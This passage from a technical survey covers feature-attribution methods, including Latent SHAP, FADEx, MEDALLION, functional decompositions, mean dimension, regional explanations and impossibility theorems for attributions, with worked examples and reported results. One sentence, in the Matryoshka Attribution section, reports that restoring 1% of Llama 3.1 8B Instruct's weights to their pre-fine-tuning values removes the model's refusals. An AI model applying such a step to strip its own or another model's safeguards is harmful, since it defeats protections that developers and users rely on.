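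*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) extends integrated gradients to any differentiable transformation with a differentiable inverse. For real-valued features, the method applies the usual formula to f′ and transforms the baseline in the same way as the input. Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, so the method calculates separate scores for the real and imaginary parts and adds them. The feature scores still satisfy completeness.

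Kechris and colleagues tested the method on a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the highest-scoring 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the highest-scoring 3% of time points. This is weak evidence that the frequency scores are more accurate, because a pulse is concentrated in a few frequencies, and deleting those removes far more of the signal than deleting a few moments does. Their test on a seizure detector is more convincing because it compares deletions of the same kind. They separated brain recordings into independent sources, such as seizure activity and muscle movement. Deleting the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability by 0.177, compared with 0.008 for a random source.

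The guarantees don't cover transformations without an exact inverse. One option for these is to train a network to produce an input from the new features. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) uses such a network to calculate Shapley values. The method mixes the features of two images, converts the result back into an image and runs the model on it. The explanation then depends partly on the trained network. If that network has learned to add wrinkles whenever the hair is grey, the score for grey hair will include the effect of wrinkles.

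### Latent SHAP

Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, propose a method that needs no inverse at all. It only needs a function that calculates the new features from an input, such as a classifier that recognises smiles in photographs. To estimate the output for a changed set of features, it looks at the model's outputs for known examples with similar features. For a face, it works as follows:

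1. Take a sample of background images.
2. Calculate the new features (smiling, wearing a hat and so on) of each image.
3. Create two kinds of mixtures. In the first, some pixels come from the face being explained and the rest from a background image. In the second, the new features are mixed in the same way, so there is a list of features but no image to go with it.
4. Run the model on the mixed images and calculate their new features. This gives a library of feature lists with known outputs.
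5. Measure how close each mixed feature list from step 3 is to each list in the library.
6. Estimate the output for each mixed feature list as a weighted average of the library's outputs, with more weight on closer examples.
7. Average these estimates for each set of known features, which gives the value function.
8. Fit the KernelSHAP regression to these values to get one score per feature.

The sixth step replaces the inverse with an average over examples in the library, so the method doesn't have to choose one input from the preimage. Suppose the new features in the running example are s = x1 + x2 and x3, and we want the output for s = 1 and x3 = 1. If the library contains all eight inputs and only exact matches count, the estimate is the average output for (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which is 0.5. In the injective version of the example, which adds 0.01x1 + 0.02x2, the two outputs are 0.51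 and 0.52, so the estimate is 0.515.

In practice, close but inexact matches count too. In the paper's printed formula, closeness ranges from 0 to 1 and each example's weight is proportional to e raised to its closeness, so the closest example gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of the farthest. Unless the software weights close examples more heavily than this, all the estimates will be pulled towards the overall average and the scores will be too small.

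### How well does Latent SHAP work?

The only numerical test of Latent SHAP used an invertible transformation, so that the correct scores could be calculated. Bitton and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether the sum of four features was larger than the sum of four others, and used all eight principal components as the new features. They calculated the correct scores by applying KernelSHAP with the inverse of PCA, and compared them with the scores Latent SHAP produced using only the forward transformation.

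With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity was 0.93. With noise added to the principal components, at a standard deviation below 15% of each component's own, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.90 for large enough background samples. Calculating ordinary SHAP scores for the original features and then transforming them with PCA did very poorly.

This is good evidence that the method can recover the relative sizes of scores in a simple case. But cosine similarity ignores scale, so scores that were all ten times too small would still give a similarity of 1. The test also doesn't show how well the method works in the situation it was designed for, where many inputs share the same features.

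For that situation, Bitton and colleagues used photographs of celebrities. One network predicted whether people had labelled a face as attractive, and a second predicted 39 other attributes, such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". The researchers judged the explanations by eye and found them more informative than coloured pixels. The scores over many images also corresponded well with the correlations between each attribute and attractiveness in the data.

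The second comparison can't distinguish an attribute the model uses from one that is only correlated with such an attribute. Suppose a new feature c agrees with x1 in 75% of rows, and the model in the running example ignores c. If we explain only c, exact matching gives an estimated output of 0.625 when c is on and 0.375 when it is off. Latent SHAP would credit c, although changing c alone never changes the output. Explaining x1 as well would remove this credit under exact matching, but giving weight to near matches would restore some of it. In the photographs, "heavy makeup" could get a high score because the model responds to makeup, or to something else about the faces of people who wear it.

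The size of the background sample also affects the ranking. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important attribute with 50 background images but was not in the top nine with 150. No later work seems to have tested Latent SHAP on a non-invertible transformation with known effects. Computer-generated faces would allow such a test, because researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure how the model's output changes.

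### Which features determine a point's position on a map?

Scientists often use t-SNE or UMAP to draw data with many features as a two-dimensional map, on which similar data points usually appear close together. The positions on the map are the output to explain, and the features are the original measurements. This resembles the first case, except that standard t-SNE provides no function to query, because it arranges all the points together and can't place a new one on an existing map. Rerunning it with one measurement changed could move every point.

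Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, estimate the missing function near each point from its neighbours. The method, from July 2026, has three steps:

1. Find the point's nearest neighbours in the original data. For each one, record how its features and its map position differ from those of the point.
2. Fit a linear map J that predicts the differences in position from the differences in features. Closer neighbours get more weight, and a penalty keeps the coefficients small.
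3. Split J by singular value decomposition. This finds the direction v1 in feature space that moves the point most on the map, and a direction v2 at right angles to it. The corresponding amounts of stretching are λ1 and λ2.

The score of feature j is then

φj = |v1j xj| + (λ2/λ1) |v2j xj|.

Suppose raising the first feature by 1 moves the point 3 units to the right, and raising the second by 1 moves it 1 unit up. Then λ1 = 3 and λ2 = 1, and a point with feature values (1, 2) gets scores of 1 and 0.67. But if we measure the second feature from a different zero, so that its value becomes 0, its score becomes 0 too, even though raising it by 1 still moves the point 1 unit up. As with gradient times input, the score depends on an implicit baseline of zero.

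This weakens one of the main tests. Meneses and colleagues generated three clusters with 12 features and made each cluster differ from the others in four of them by shifting those four by 2 or −2, while the rest stayed between 0 and 1. FADEx gave high scores to the right four features in each cluster. But unless Meneses and colleagues rescaled the data first, the shifted features would tend to score higher even if the fitted slopes were uninformative, because the formula multiplies by feature values.

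A second test on images of handwritten digits gives better support. Removing the 15 pixels that FADEx scored highest from the zeros and redrawing the map moved many of the zeros in among other digits, with both t-SNE and UMAP. Removing the pixels chosen by LXDR, an earlier method that fits a separate linear model for each map coordinate, disrupted the UMAP cluster much less. ClusterShapley, which scores features by their contribution to predefined clusters, did about as well as FADEx.

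FADEx also reports λ1 as a measure of how much the map stretches a neighbourhood. On seven datasets, λ1's correlation with the ratio of map distances to original distances ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 for t-SNE and from 0.56 to 0.92 for UMAP. In a t-SNE map of pet photographs, some cats and dogs appeared together in small clusters. The feature scores showed that features of the fences and grids in these pictures had determined their positions.

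In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to reproduce the map positions from the original features, which gives them a function they can run on any input. They then apply integrated gradients to each of the two map coordinates and add up the absolute scores for each feature.

For a t-SNE map of 64-pixel digit images, they compared these scores with those from a neural network and a random forest trained to recognise the digits. MEDALLION's scores had an average correlation of 0.38 with the neural network's and 0.36 with the random forest's. BIR and LIMEADE, which fit local linear models, had correlations between −0.02 and 0.11. This suggests that MEDALLION finds pixels that distinguish digits, but t-SNE was not given the digit labels, so the classifiers' scores can't be treated as the correct scores for the map.

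Jung and colleagues also used gene activity to explain t-SNE maps of cells. For immune cells, the highest-scoring genes included known markers of B cells, as well as markers of natural killer cells, even though natural killer cells had no separate region on the map. For astrocytes, a type of brain cell whose gene activity was hard to reconstruct from the map, the top ten genes contained no consistent markers.

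Adding the two coordinates' scores makes the result depend on the map's rotation. t-SNE is optimized only to match distances, so a rotated map is equally good. Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) to a point's position and another contributes (0.7, 0.7). Their scores are 1 and 1.4. If we rotate the map by 45 degrees, the scores become about 1.4 and 1, and the ranking reverses. Using the length of each feature's contribution vector would avoid this problem. FADEx also avoids it, because rotating the map does not change v1, v2 or the amounts of stretching.

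Jung and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that MEDALLION explains the network that copies the map, which may use different features from the original method. If one gene's activity always matches another's, a network that uses only the first can reproduce every position perfectly and give the second a score of zero. FADEx would give two identical features equal coefficients, but this is also a product of the fitting rule, because its penalty splits the coefficient equally between them. Neither method can show from the finished map what would happen if only one of the two genes changed.

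## When are single-feature and pairwise effects enough?

Main effects, pairwise interactions and new features such as x1 + x2 are all simplified descriptions of a model. We can decide whether a description is enough by measuring what it leaves out.

A low-order summary keeps only the main effects and pairwise interactions. If the features are independent, it leaves out the share of the output's variance that comes from the omitted components. In the running example, the main effects alone leave out 25% of the variance, and adding the interaction between x1 and x2 reduces this to zero. If the features are correlated, we instead measure the summary's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and the model's outputs, divided by the variance of the outputs.

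For a summary s = T(x), such as a sum of inputs, we can use the law of total variance:

Var(f) = Var(E[f | s]) + E[Var(f | s)].

The best prediction from s explains Var(E[f | s]) of the output's variance. The remaining variance, E[Var(f | s)], is the average variance of the output among inputs with the same s. It is zero exactly when s determines the output.

| What we know in the running example | Variance left | Share of the total |
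|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2, and x3 | 0 | 0% |
| x1 + x2 only | 1/16 | 25% |
| x1 + x3 only | 1/8 | 50% |

We can check the last row by computing the output's variance for each value of x1 + x3. When the sum is 0, the output is always 0, so the variance is 0. When the sum is 1, the output is 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 otherwise, so the variance is 1/8. When the sum is 2, the output is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/4. These sums have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average variance is 1/8, half of the output's total variance of 1/4.

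An injective summary determines the input, and therefore the output, but it may be no simpler than the input. The sum x1 + x2 is not injective, but here it loses nothing that affects the output. The only pairs it fails to distinguish are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give the same output for any x3.

Whether a summary is enough also depends on the question. If we want to know how the average output changes with x1, the main effect of x1 is enough, however strong the interactions are. But to find how the output changes when x1 goes from 1 to 0 at (1, 0, 1), we also need the pairwise effect.

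### Three-bit parity

Low-order summaries can also fail completely. The three-bit parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are independent fair coin flips. Even if we know two of them, the output still depends on the third, so its average stays at 1/2. Every main effect and every pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and the three-way component, which is always 1/2 or −1/2, contains all the variance. The partial dependence curves and pairwise surfaces are flat, even though switching any one input always changes the output.

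The sum x1 + x2 + x3 determines this output exactly, since parity is 0, 1, 0 and 1 for sums of 0, 1, 2 and 3. So a model can be simple even when a low-order summary fails to describe it, and a different kind of summary may work.

The failure also depends on the inputs being on half the time. If each input is on 90% of the time, the main effects of the same function explain 60% of the variance, the pairwise interactions 34% and the three-way interaction 6%. The main effects are large because any two inputs are usually both on, and switching the third off then lowers the output from 1 to 0. A summary that works well on real data may therefore do so partly because the data are lopsided.

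Missing combinations can have the same effect. In their paper on categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues consider two inputs that are never on together. Only three combinations are left, so a constant and two main effects can reproduce any function of the two inputs on the data. If x1 and x2 in the running example were never on together, the summary x3/2 would fit every row exactly, but it would be wrong by 1 for any new input with both on.

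### Mean dimension

The mean dimension describes the typical size of a model's interactions in one number. It is the average number of features in a component, weighted by the component's share of the variance:

D = ΣS |S| × Var(fS) / Var(f).

The running example has three main effects and one pairwise interaction, each with a quarter of the variance, so its mean dimension is D = (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25. An additive model has a mean dimension of 1, and the parity of three fair coin flips has a mean dimension of 3.

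We can calculate the mean dimension without the components. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) uses Art Owen's result that the mean dimension is the sum of the total Sobol indices. To estimate one of these indices, we replace the feature's value with its value from another random row, square the change in output, average over many rows, and divide by twice the output's variance. In the running example, this gives the same total indices as before, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.25.

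The mean dimension D limits how much of the variance a summary of single-feature and pairwise effects can miss. Components with three or more features have at least two more features than a main effect, so together they account for at most (D − 1)/2 of the variance. For D = 1.25, that is 12.5%. Once D reaches 3, the limit is no longer informative because it is at least 100%. The summary can still be good when D is high, because an interaction among many features can raise D a lot while accounting for little of the variance.

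Hahn and colleagues credit Owen and Hoyt with the first measurements for neural networks. Owen and Hoyt drew the inputs from 13 different distributions and always found a mean dimension much lower than the number of inputs. Hahn and colleagues added these figures:

| What the network learned | Network | Inputs | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami function, a standard test case | small network | 3 | 1.24 |
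| Simulator of leaks from a nuclear waste site | small network | 12 | 2.10 |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | LeNet-5 | 3,072 | 2.97 |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | DenseNet-121 | 3,072 | 5.55 |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | ResNet-101 | 3,072 | 7.91 |

For the Ishigami function, the correct value is also 1.24. The mean dimension grew during training and then levelled off. It was also higher for deeper networks, but only up to a point. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all had mean dimensions between 7.6 and 8.1.

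The figures for photographs are rougher than the others. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, Hahn and colleagues put an inverse PCA layer in front of each network and measured the interactions between principal components, which are uncorrelated but not independent. They explained the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and the interactions would have been different on another scale. The networks also misclassified 19% to 30% of the test images, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Still, values between 3 and 8 are small compared with 3,072 inputs, but too large to guarantee that pairs are enough. For language models, the tests of SPEX already showed that explanations with interactions predict the output better than single-feature scores.

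### How much do pairs leave out in practice?

A May 2026 paper by Ferrere and colleagues gives more direct evidence for tabular data. They approximated several trained models using main effects alone or main effects plus pairwise effects. The table shows the share of each model's output variance that each approximation reproduced. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds its single-feature curves and pairwise surfaces from small boosted trees.

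| Dataset | Features | Boosted trees | Neural network | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 8 | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| California house prices | 8 | 86% | 88%* | 89% |
| Census income | 14 | 91%* | 94%* | 90%* |
| Stability of an electrical grid | 12 | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 85% | 99% | 97% |
| Superconductors | 81 | 86%* | 89%* | 88%* |

\* main effects only

These shares are probably too low. An EBM for house prices has no interactions of three or more features, so main effects and pairs should reproduce it completely, but the approximation reached only 89%. The missing 11% must come from the method, which fits a limited number of polynomials and estimates the distribution of the features. Some of the shortfall for the trees and networks probably has the same cause. On the other hand, six familiar datasets are a small sample, and main effects explained almost nothing in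 the poker-hand classifier discussed earlier.

*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) avoids most of this estimation error with MJBoost, a model whose components we can calculate almost exactly. MJBoost is a sum of units. Each unit adds up one curve per feature, then passes the total through another curve. The threshold unit in the running example has this form, because it adds x1 and x2 and applies a ReLU to the sum minus 1. To average such a unit over its unknown features, we only need the distribution of the sum of their curves.

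In November 2026, Cheon and colleagues reported results for 35 regression tasks. The median share of variance was 95% for main effects, 5.7% for pairs and 0.8% for larger interactions. (These are separate medians, so they needn't add up to 100%.) Removing the larger interactions raised the prediction error by a median of 4.1%. But the error became 21 times as large on the task of predicting video game frame rates, and 3.5 to 13 times as large on three others.

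Dropping a component with a small share of the variance can greatly increase the error of a very accurate model. Suppose a model's squared error is 0.5% of the variance, and we drop a component that accounts for another 0.8%. If the component is uncorrelated with the existing error, the squared error rises to 1.3%, so the typical error grows by about 60%. For predictions, we should therefore compare the share we drop with the model's own error rather than with the total variance.

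A low-order model trained directly can also predict better than the low-order part of a full model. For a model of the noise from an aircraft wing section, main effects and pairs explained 84% of the variance. The typical error was 1.10 decibels for the full model, 3.41 for its low-order part, and 1.55 for an EBM, a low-order model trained directly. The EBM probably did better than the low-order part because its curves and surfaces were fitted to predict the real, correlated data, whereas Cheon and colleagues calculated the full model's components as if the features were independent.

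Single-feature and pairwise effects are enough for a sum of depth-two trees. Each path from the root to a leaf uses at most two features, so the model can't contain a three-way interaction. For deeper trees, *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) recommends stopping at pairs by default because larger interactions are rarely important in practice. The 35 tasks support this as a starting point, but the four exceptions show that we still need to check for larger interactions.

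### Additive models against unrestricted ones

Pairs don't seem to capture everything useful in tabular data, because additive models with pairs predict less well than some other models. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods by Elo rating. After tuning and averaging several versions of each model, the rating was 1292 for the EBM (an additive model with pairs), 1532 for LightGBM (boosted trees) and 1569 for RealMLP (a neural network). A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so LightGBM should beat the EBM in about 80% of comparisons.

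The differences in error were smaller than these odds might suggest. On average, the best method for a dataset had an error 14.4% below the EBM's and 8.3% below LightGBM's. Unrestricted models have since improved. Models pretrained on tables took the top places in the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods on 51 datasets. The EBM is therefore probably further behind the best models now.

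Other additive models do better. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines smooth curves and surfaces at several levels of detail. In tests on 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 methods for regression and 7th of 32 for classification. Three-way terms brought no clear improvement in early experiments and required too much computation to test fully. By contrast, Cheon and colleagues' MJBoost had a lower error than the EBM on 21 of the 35 regression tasks and a higher one on only two. But the two models were about equally good on 32 two-class tasks, so the benefit of larger interactions depends a lot on the task.

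A few well-chosen interactions can be enough. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with four selected interactions predicted better than XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on the datasets tested.

An additive model can also have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut a connected region out of each of 22 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. On average, the share of variance explained fell by 0.25 less for their model than for LightGBM, and it fell less on 18 of the 22 datasets. Two datasets account for most of that average difference, and without them it is 0.10. The results support using smooth low-order models to fill gaps in the data, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from smoothness and how much from leaving out larger interactions.

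A model whose only interactions are pairwise can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that fitted pair surfaces often have too many irregular bumps to check against what is known about the subject. Koike limits each surface to a single smooth hill, and the resulting model still comes close to the accuracy of ordinary additive models with pairs on six datasets.

### Splitting the data into regions

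If an interaction is too strong to ignore, we can sometimes divide the data into regions where it is weak and summarise each region separately. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, propose a method called GADGET that looks for such regions:

1. Draw the ICE curves of each feature of interest and subtract each curve's own average, so that differences in height disappear.
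2. Add up the squared distances between these curves and their average curve. The total is zero if the feature has no interactions.
3. Try every way to split the data in two on one feature, and calculate the totals within the two groups.
4. Make the split that lowers the totals most, then repeat the search within each group.

In the running example, the centred curves for x1 run from −0.5 to 0.5 when x2 is on and stay at 0 when x2 is off. Splitting on x3 leaves the same mixture of curves in both groups. Splitting on x2 gives one group where the output is x1 + x3/2 and another where it is x3/2, so main effects are enough within each group.

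Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET removes all such differences after enough splits, as long as it can split on every feature involved. They tested it on a neural network trained on data where x1 has a slope of 3 if x3 is positive and −3 otherwise. The overall partial dependence curve for x1 was nearly flat, but one split near x3 = 0 recovered both slopes.

Smooth interactions need more regions. For the product x1x2, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, splitting the range of x2 in half leaves a quarter of the interaction's variance. Four equal regions leave a sixteenth, but the reader then has four sets of curves to read.

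Searching one split at a time can also fail on parity, as it would for the trees in ProxySPEX. If we only look for regions where x1 has a stable effect, splitting on x2 alone or x3 alone doesn't appear to make the effect more stable. A search that stops there never finds the four regions that would work, which come from splitting on both x2 and x3.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) groups inputs by feature importance instead of feature values. This can group inputs for which the model uses the same features, even if their irrelevant features differ.

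### Regions where the methods agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, look for regions where it matters little how a method treats interactions or fills in removed features. Their example is the model

f = 3x1x2 + x3 + 2x4,

where x2 and x3 are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x4 varies around x3 with a standard deviation of 1. The feature x1 is independent of the others and averages zero.

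The effect of x1 is zero if we average over x2, and 3x1x2 if we keep x2 at its actual value. After we split on x2, both methods give 3x1 in one region and −3x1 in the other.

Marginal and conditional averaging give different effects for x4 because x4 is correlated with x3. Marginal averaging gives 2x4. Conditional averaging adds the expected value of x3 given x4, which raises the effect at x4 = 1 from 2 to about 2.76. Splitting on x3 fixes its value in each region, so the two methods then give the same effect.

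GRANITE builds a decision tree that reduces the difference between two chosen methods, and removes splits that help too little. In January 2026, Herbinger and colleagues tested it on models of hourly bike rentals. They learned the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data, as a percentage of the disagreement without regions. For boosted trees, it was:

| What differs between the two methods | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
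|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, in effect curves | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions, in importance scores | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Marginal or conditional averaging, in effect curves | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Marginal or conditional averaging, in importance scores | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar results. The regions were also easy to understand. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

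Agreement between methods is only useful if the regions are large enough for the features to vary. In a tiny region, all methods agree because every feature is nearly constant and there is almost nothing to explain. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly and that smooth changes may require many regions.

Allowing pairwise effects within regions can reduce the number of regions needed. For the bike rentals, GRANITE then split only on working days and kept a joint effect surface for hour and temperature in each region. For three-bit parity, after a split on x3, the output in each region depends only on x1 and x2, so a pairwise interaction describes it completely.

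### A test to run before relying on a summary

The model fingerprint calculates a residual for every prediction, and we can do the same for any summary by subtracting its prediction from the model's output. We can then test the summary as follows:

1. Write down the question, the output and its scale, and the inputs the answer should cover. Decide how large an error would change the answer.
2. Estimate the main effects and pairwise interactions from one set of rows. If the question is about the model rather than the data, use marginal averaging.
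3. Query the model on inputs that played no part in the estimate. Include new real rows, and copies of rows with one or several features changed if the question is about changes. For each kind of input, calculate the share of variance left out and look at the largest errors. If none of 300 random queries has an error that matters, we can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 1% of inputs of that kind.
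4. Find out where the residuals are large, for instance by fitting a small decision tree to their squares. If they are concentrated in one part of the data, summarise that part separately. If they depend on three known features, add the triple. If they are large everywhere, as for parity, try another kind of summary, such as a sum. Then test the new version on new queries, since the old ones influenced the choice.
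5. Report the result together with the inputs and the question it holds for. For the wing-section model, main effects and pairs are enough to describe how the noise falls, on average, as the wing tilts further into the wind. They are not enough to predict the noise of a particular design, because the typical error would be three times that of the full model.

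## What can an exact attribution still fail to tell?

A low-order summary can mislead because it leaves out part of the model. Shapley values and integrated-gradients scores can mislead even when we calculate them exactly and they add up to the right total, because people often use them to answer a different question. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, but a positive score for income only means that the model's output was higher than it would have been with a baseline income.

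*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that using scores in this way can be no better than guessing. The result covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

### Three models with the same score

Suppose a model has a single input x, and we want to explain its output at x = 1 against a baseline of 0. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). The following models all get a score of 1:

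| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output if x rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Raising x increases the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. We can't tell from the score which of these will happen.

We can also change the score to any number without changing the model's behaviour near x = 1. Adding a × ReLU(1/2 − x) to the first model changes nothing for x above 1/2 but raises the output at the baseline by a/2. The score becomes 1 − a/2, which is 0 for a = 2 and −9 for a = 20. This also works if we average over data instead of using a single baseline, as long as some of the data lie below 1/2.

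For models with several features, Bilodeau and colleagues use a sum of one-variable functions and change the shape of each function separately. With integrated gradients and marginal SHAP, changing one feature's function changes only that feature's score. Any list of scores can therefore be consistent with a rising, flat or falling response to each feature.

### The theorem

To state the theorem, we can treat the question as a statistical test. Let F1 be the models whose output rises when we raise feature j slightly from its value in x, and F0 the models whose output falls. A test h takes the attributions Φ(f, x) and returns the probability of answering "rises". Its sensitivity and specificity are its lowest probabilities of being right within each group:

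Sens(h) = inf over f in F1 of h(Φ(f, x)),

Spec(h) = inf over f in F0 of [1 − h(Φ(f, x))].

If the class of models is rich enough to allow the bending described above, then every test satisfies

Sens(h) + Spec(h) ≤ 1.

Guessing alone gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. For example, if we ignore the attributions and answer "rises" 70% of the time, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the specificity is 0.3.

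The proof needs only two models with the same attribution scores, one from each group. Any test that uses only these scores has the same input for both models, so it returns "rises" with the same probability q for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q, and its specificity is at most 1 − q.

This result doesn't depend on retraining or correlation, unlike the theorem of Caraker and colleagues on correlated features. It also has a different cause from the failures of the z+ rule and similar backward methods, because the scores here are correct.

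### How often are the scores misleading?

The theorem concerns the worst models in a class. How often the sign of a score is misleading depends on which models we consider, and it may be misleading less often for the models people train.

Suppose a model is ax + bx², where a and b are independent standard normal numbers, and we explain x = 1 against a baseline of 0. The score is a + b, but the slope at 1 is a + 2b. These have opposite signs in about 10% of cases, so the score is a fairly good guide to the slope's direction here, though it can be wrong for any particular model. If we replace bx² with bx¹⁰, the slope becomes a + 10b, and the signs differ in about 22% of cases.

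Two common tasks depend on how a model responds to local changes in its input. Recourse means finding a change to the input that would improve the outcome, and identifying spurious features means checking whether the output depends on a feature that should be irrelevant. In the three-model example, the score of 1 doesn't show whether raising x would help, or whether the output near x = 1 depends on x at all.

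The theorem doesn't cover gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) or LIME, because they aren't complete. They measure the model's behaviour near the input, whereas the attributions from a complete method must add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. In the table above, the gradients at x = 1 are 1, 0 and −1, which distinguish the three models, but they reliably predict only the effect of small changes in x.

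### Which models escape?

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models because each feature's slope is the same everywhere. The score of feature j is βj times the feature's difference from its baseline, so we can divide by that difference to recover βj.

The problem also affects additive models, since the counterexamples are sums of one-variable functions. This seems to conflict with a published reply, *InstaSHAP*, in which Enouen and Liu (2025) prove that SHAP can answer every question about a class of models if and only if those models contain no interactions.

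The two results are compatible because the Shapley values of an additive model at many inputs trace out each feature's curve, while a single score gives only one point on it. In the third model above, the scores at x = 1 and x = 1.1 are 1 and 0.9, which together show that the output falls between those inputs.

Enouen and Liu derive a practical check from their theorem, in which the user trains an additive model on the same data and treats SHAP with caution if the additive model can't match the original model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions. Reproducing the predictions is the stronger test, because two models can be equally accurate and still work differently. They found a large gap between additive models and ordinary networks on the task of classifying birds in photographs. Even if a model passes the check, a single score is not a guide to local changes.

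*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) takes another way out, dropping completeness while keeping linearity.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then querying the model about it. If we want to know how often raising a feature by up to a certain amount improves the output, we can draw random increases within that range, run the model on each and count the improvements. In the three-model example, a single extra query at x = 1.1 shows what an increase of 0.1 would do.

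The number of queries needn't grow with the complexity of the model. By a standard bound, 738 random comparisons are enough to estimate how often a higher income helps, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But sampling can't rule out exceptions in a very small region, so it can't prove that a higher income always helps.

Separate queries become expensive when the features are the internal parts of a language model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train the scores to do a specified job. Their method ranks components, such as attention heads or neurons, by how much the model needs them to keep its behaviour on a task:

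1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Choose a random budget k, and turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's value replaced by a mixture. Its weight determines how much of its own value it keeps, and the rest comes from a run on a contrasting input.
4. Adjust the scores so that the output moves closer to the original behaviour, then repeat from step 2.

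Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method. They say that only the order of the scores matters, so the scores needn't sum to a particular total, and that the training optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But after one step of simple gradient descent, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients, an older method. Later steps can correct the scores because each step runs the model again with the current ones.

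In September 2026 the method led a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. This gap probably exaggerates its advantage, because the benchmark measures how well the kept components preserve the difference between two output scores, and that difference can grow far beyond its original size. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a second measure, based on how often the model still gives the right answer the higher score.

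A more direct demonstration used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Restoring the top-ranked 1% of its weights to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove the model's refusals while keeping its capabilities.

A ranking can't represent every interaction. In the running example at (1, 1, 1), with removed features set to zero, the best single feature to keep is x3, which gives an output of 0.5, but the best pair is x1 and x2, which gives 1. No ranking can put x3 first and also have x1 and x2 as its top two.

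### When does an explanation narrow the possibilities?

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly how much we learn about a model from an explanation of one prediction. They compare all the models in a class that make the same prediction for the input with the subset that also have the same explanation.

By one definition, an explanation is informative if the set of models still possible after seeing it is less complex than the set possible before. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures roughly how well the functions in a set can match random labels on the data. An explanation can rule out many models without being informative in this sense, because the remaining models may still be flexible enough to do almost anything where the explanation doesn't constrain them.

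| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with small slopes and curvature |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | shallow decision trees |
| Nearest input with a different outcome | all differentiable functions | functions with a limited rate of change |

The gradient gives the exact slope at one point, but that slope alone doesn't limit how much the output can change when an input moves by a fixed amount. Suppose the slope is 2 at some value of x, and the slope changes by at most 1 for each unit of x. Raising x by 1 must then raise the output by between 1.5 and 2.5. Without this limit on the change in slope, the output could rise or fall by any amount.

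A developer can therefore make explanations informative by disclosing that the model is simple or smooth, or that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without this information could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

This criterion is demanding because it depends on what an explanation reveals about the whole model. An applicant who plans one small change may need only the local slope. The criterion is more appropriate for an auditor who wants to check how the model treats other applicants.

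### Useful advice can't always change smoothly

Many researchers want attributions to be robust, so that a small change in the input doesn't cause a large change in the scores. For example, two nearly identical applicants should get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that robustness can conflict with giving useful advice.

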